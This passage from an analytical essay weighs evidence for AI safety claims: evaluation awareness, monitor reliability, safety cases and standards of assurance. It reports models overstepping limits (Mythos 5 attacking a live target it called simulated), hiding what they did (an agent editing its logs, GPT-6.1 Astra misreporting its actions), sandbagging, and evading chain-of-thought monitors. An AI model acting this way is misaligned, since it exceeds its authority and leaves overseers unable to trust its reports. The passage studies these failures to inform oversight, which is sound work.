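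The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A regulator that only counted known incidents would therefore reward companies for not looking.

### When a model recognises a test

A test supports a claim about real use only if the model would behave the same way in both. Suppose a model stays within its limits in 2,995 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 300 or so show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. They support 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, not the 1 in 1,000 that all 2,995 would have supported. This calculation assumes that someone can tell which tests the model recognised.

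The Mythos 5 incident apparently involved the opposite mistake, as the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this explanation and called its incidents closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

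Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the target was real. With these signs, just before committing to its attack, the model mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of responses, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Explicitly telling the model that the target was live stopped the original attack, although in 22% of those reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So a model's belief that it is in a test, even if sincere, may not explain why it misbehaves.

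The results for newer models are hard to interpret. In the simulated copy, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the test may exaggerate what they would do in a real environment. But Mythos 5 had said the same about a real environment, and the newer models might make the same mistake.

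Some tests are also too short. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier Anthropic model went through a new 24-hour review before wider internal use, and its most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

### When a monitor finds nothing

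Developers also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. These results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to hide.

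A lack of alerts from a monitor is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected a problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a run contains misconduct. If the monitor catches 95% of misconduct and never raises false alarms, a run with no alert has about a 0.6% chance of containing misconduct. If the monitor catches only half, the chance is about 5.3%.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That probably reflects some real improvement, because Astra also did better in OpenAI's tests of whether it respects restrictions. But the result would have been the same if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitoring caught 90% of Sol's violations but only 45% of Astra's.

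Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that nothing was real.

### The evidence in the developers' favour

Anthropic's real-time monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth. OpenAI similarly replayed some of its models' past misbehaviour with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of it and missed only actions that reviewers judged minor. These results are useful, but they come from behaviour that the companies already knew about when they built the safeguards.

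Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, could reduce reliance on what a model says about itself. Anthropic's tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state reflected. But the tools can also produce false explanations, and Anthropic places more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, mainly because researchers have more experience with those kinds of evidence. Interpretability results can currently raise doubts about a safety claim more easily than they can settle them.

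Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its newer production models. In its own incidents, it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened. This finding is somewhat reassuring about motives, but it doesn't cover the AISI case, in which a Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

Internal tests can also stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company's favorable test results if it has acted on unfavorable ones.

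Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a "low" risk rating. Like "reasonable assurance", the word alone doesn't specify how large the risk is or how confident the company is in the rating.

### OpenAI's proposed safety cases for training

The Hugging Face attack came from agents in an internal evaluation, so a safety case written for a public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

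The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the guidelines ask for. Developers should:

- avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks;
- attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, to find gaps;
- keep records that agents cannot alter;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block further progress;
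- monitor actions live with "high recall", meaning that the monitor should catch a large share of bad ones, and pause a run automatically when necessary.

The guidelines place the burden of proof on the developer, since training should not continue without the documentation. But OpenAI's introduction sets no confidence level, and The Indian Express gives no figure for the thresholds or for high recall. One company could block a model that recognises 5% of tests while another allows a model that recognises 50%, and both could be following the guidelines. The guidelines also do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

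In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This resembles the staged permission for the Lagoona Beach reactor. But unlike a reactor under construction, a model in training can already do harm if its containment fails, so there is less reason to accept weaker proof at the earlier stage.

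In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI did not appear to have published a completed safety case by late November, so outsiders could not check how convincing its arguments were. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the September guidelines. He did not know whether they would be enough but thought fully applying them would be a large improvement.

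### Grading a general claim and a narrow one

These grades are editorial judgements, like those for misuse. The general claim is that the strongest models of late 2026 will stay within what people have authorised, in all their uses over the next year. The narrow claim is that one named model will not act on any outside system without permission while doing ordinary coding work for one company for a month. The model works in a sandbox without internet access, and a live monitor can pause it.

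| Standard | General claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Not met. Models from two leading developers exceeded their limits several times in 2026. | Met. The task gives the model little reason to break out, and two safeguards would have to fail. |
| Reasonable assurance | Not met. Tests failed to predict the incidents. | Not met yet, but within reach once a regulator sets rules for containment and response times. |
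| Reasonable certainty of no harm | Not met. Nobody has established a level of access at which these models are harmless. | Not met. Even without internet access, code that the model writes eventually leaves the sandbox. |
| 95/95-type bound | Not met. AISI's runs refute it for Mythos 5 in one setting, and no sample covers all settings. | Achievable, because testers can sample real coding sessions. |
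| Numerical limit on catastrophe | Not met. | Not met. The estimate would depend on failures that nobody has observed. |

The 95/95 grade gives less assurance than it seems to, because a company that runs 1,000 sessions a month could meet it and still have 50 breakouts a month.

*Affirmative safety* suggests a numerical limit of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control. Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a year, and one unauthorised act in a million leads to a catastrophe. The yearly risk stays below the limit only if fewer than one session in a million includes such an act. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million sessions without one. A large developer could collect that many, but someone would have to notice every violation, and the sessions would have to include the rare situations that could lead a model to break out. There is also no evidence for the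 assumed one-in-a-million chance that an unauthorised act leads to a catastrophe.

Reasonable assurance is the hardest standard to decide for the narrow claim. Technical rules work better for containment than for a model's intentions, because an inspector can check whether a network is disconnected or how long staff take to answer an alarm. The incident of 20 September counts against granting reasonable assurance now, since OpenAI had designed that training run to be offline. A regulator could reconsider once outside teams have tried and failed to break the new containment with the strongest available models, and staff have stopped runs within the required time in drills.
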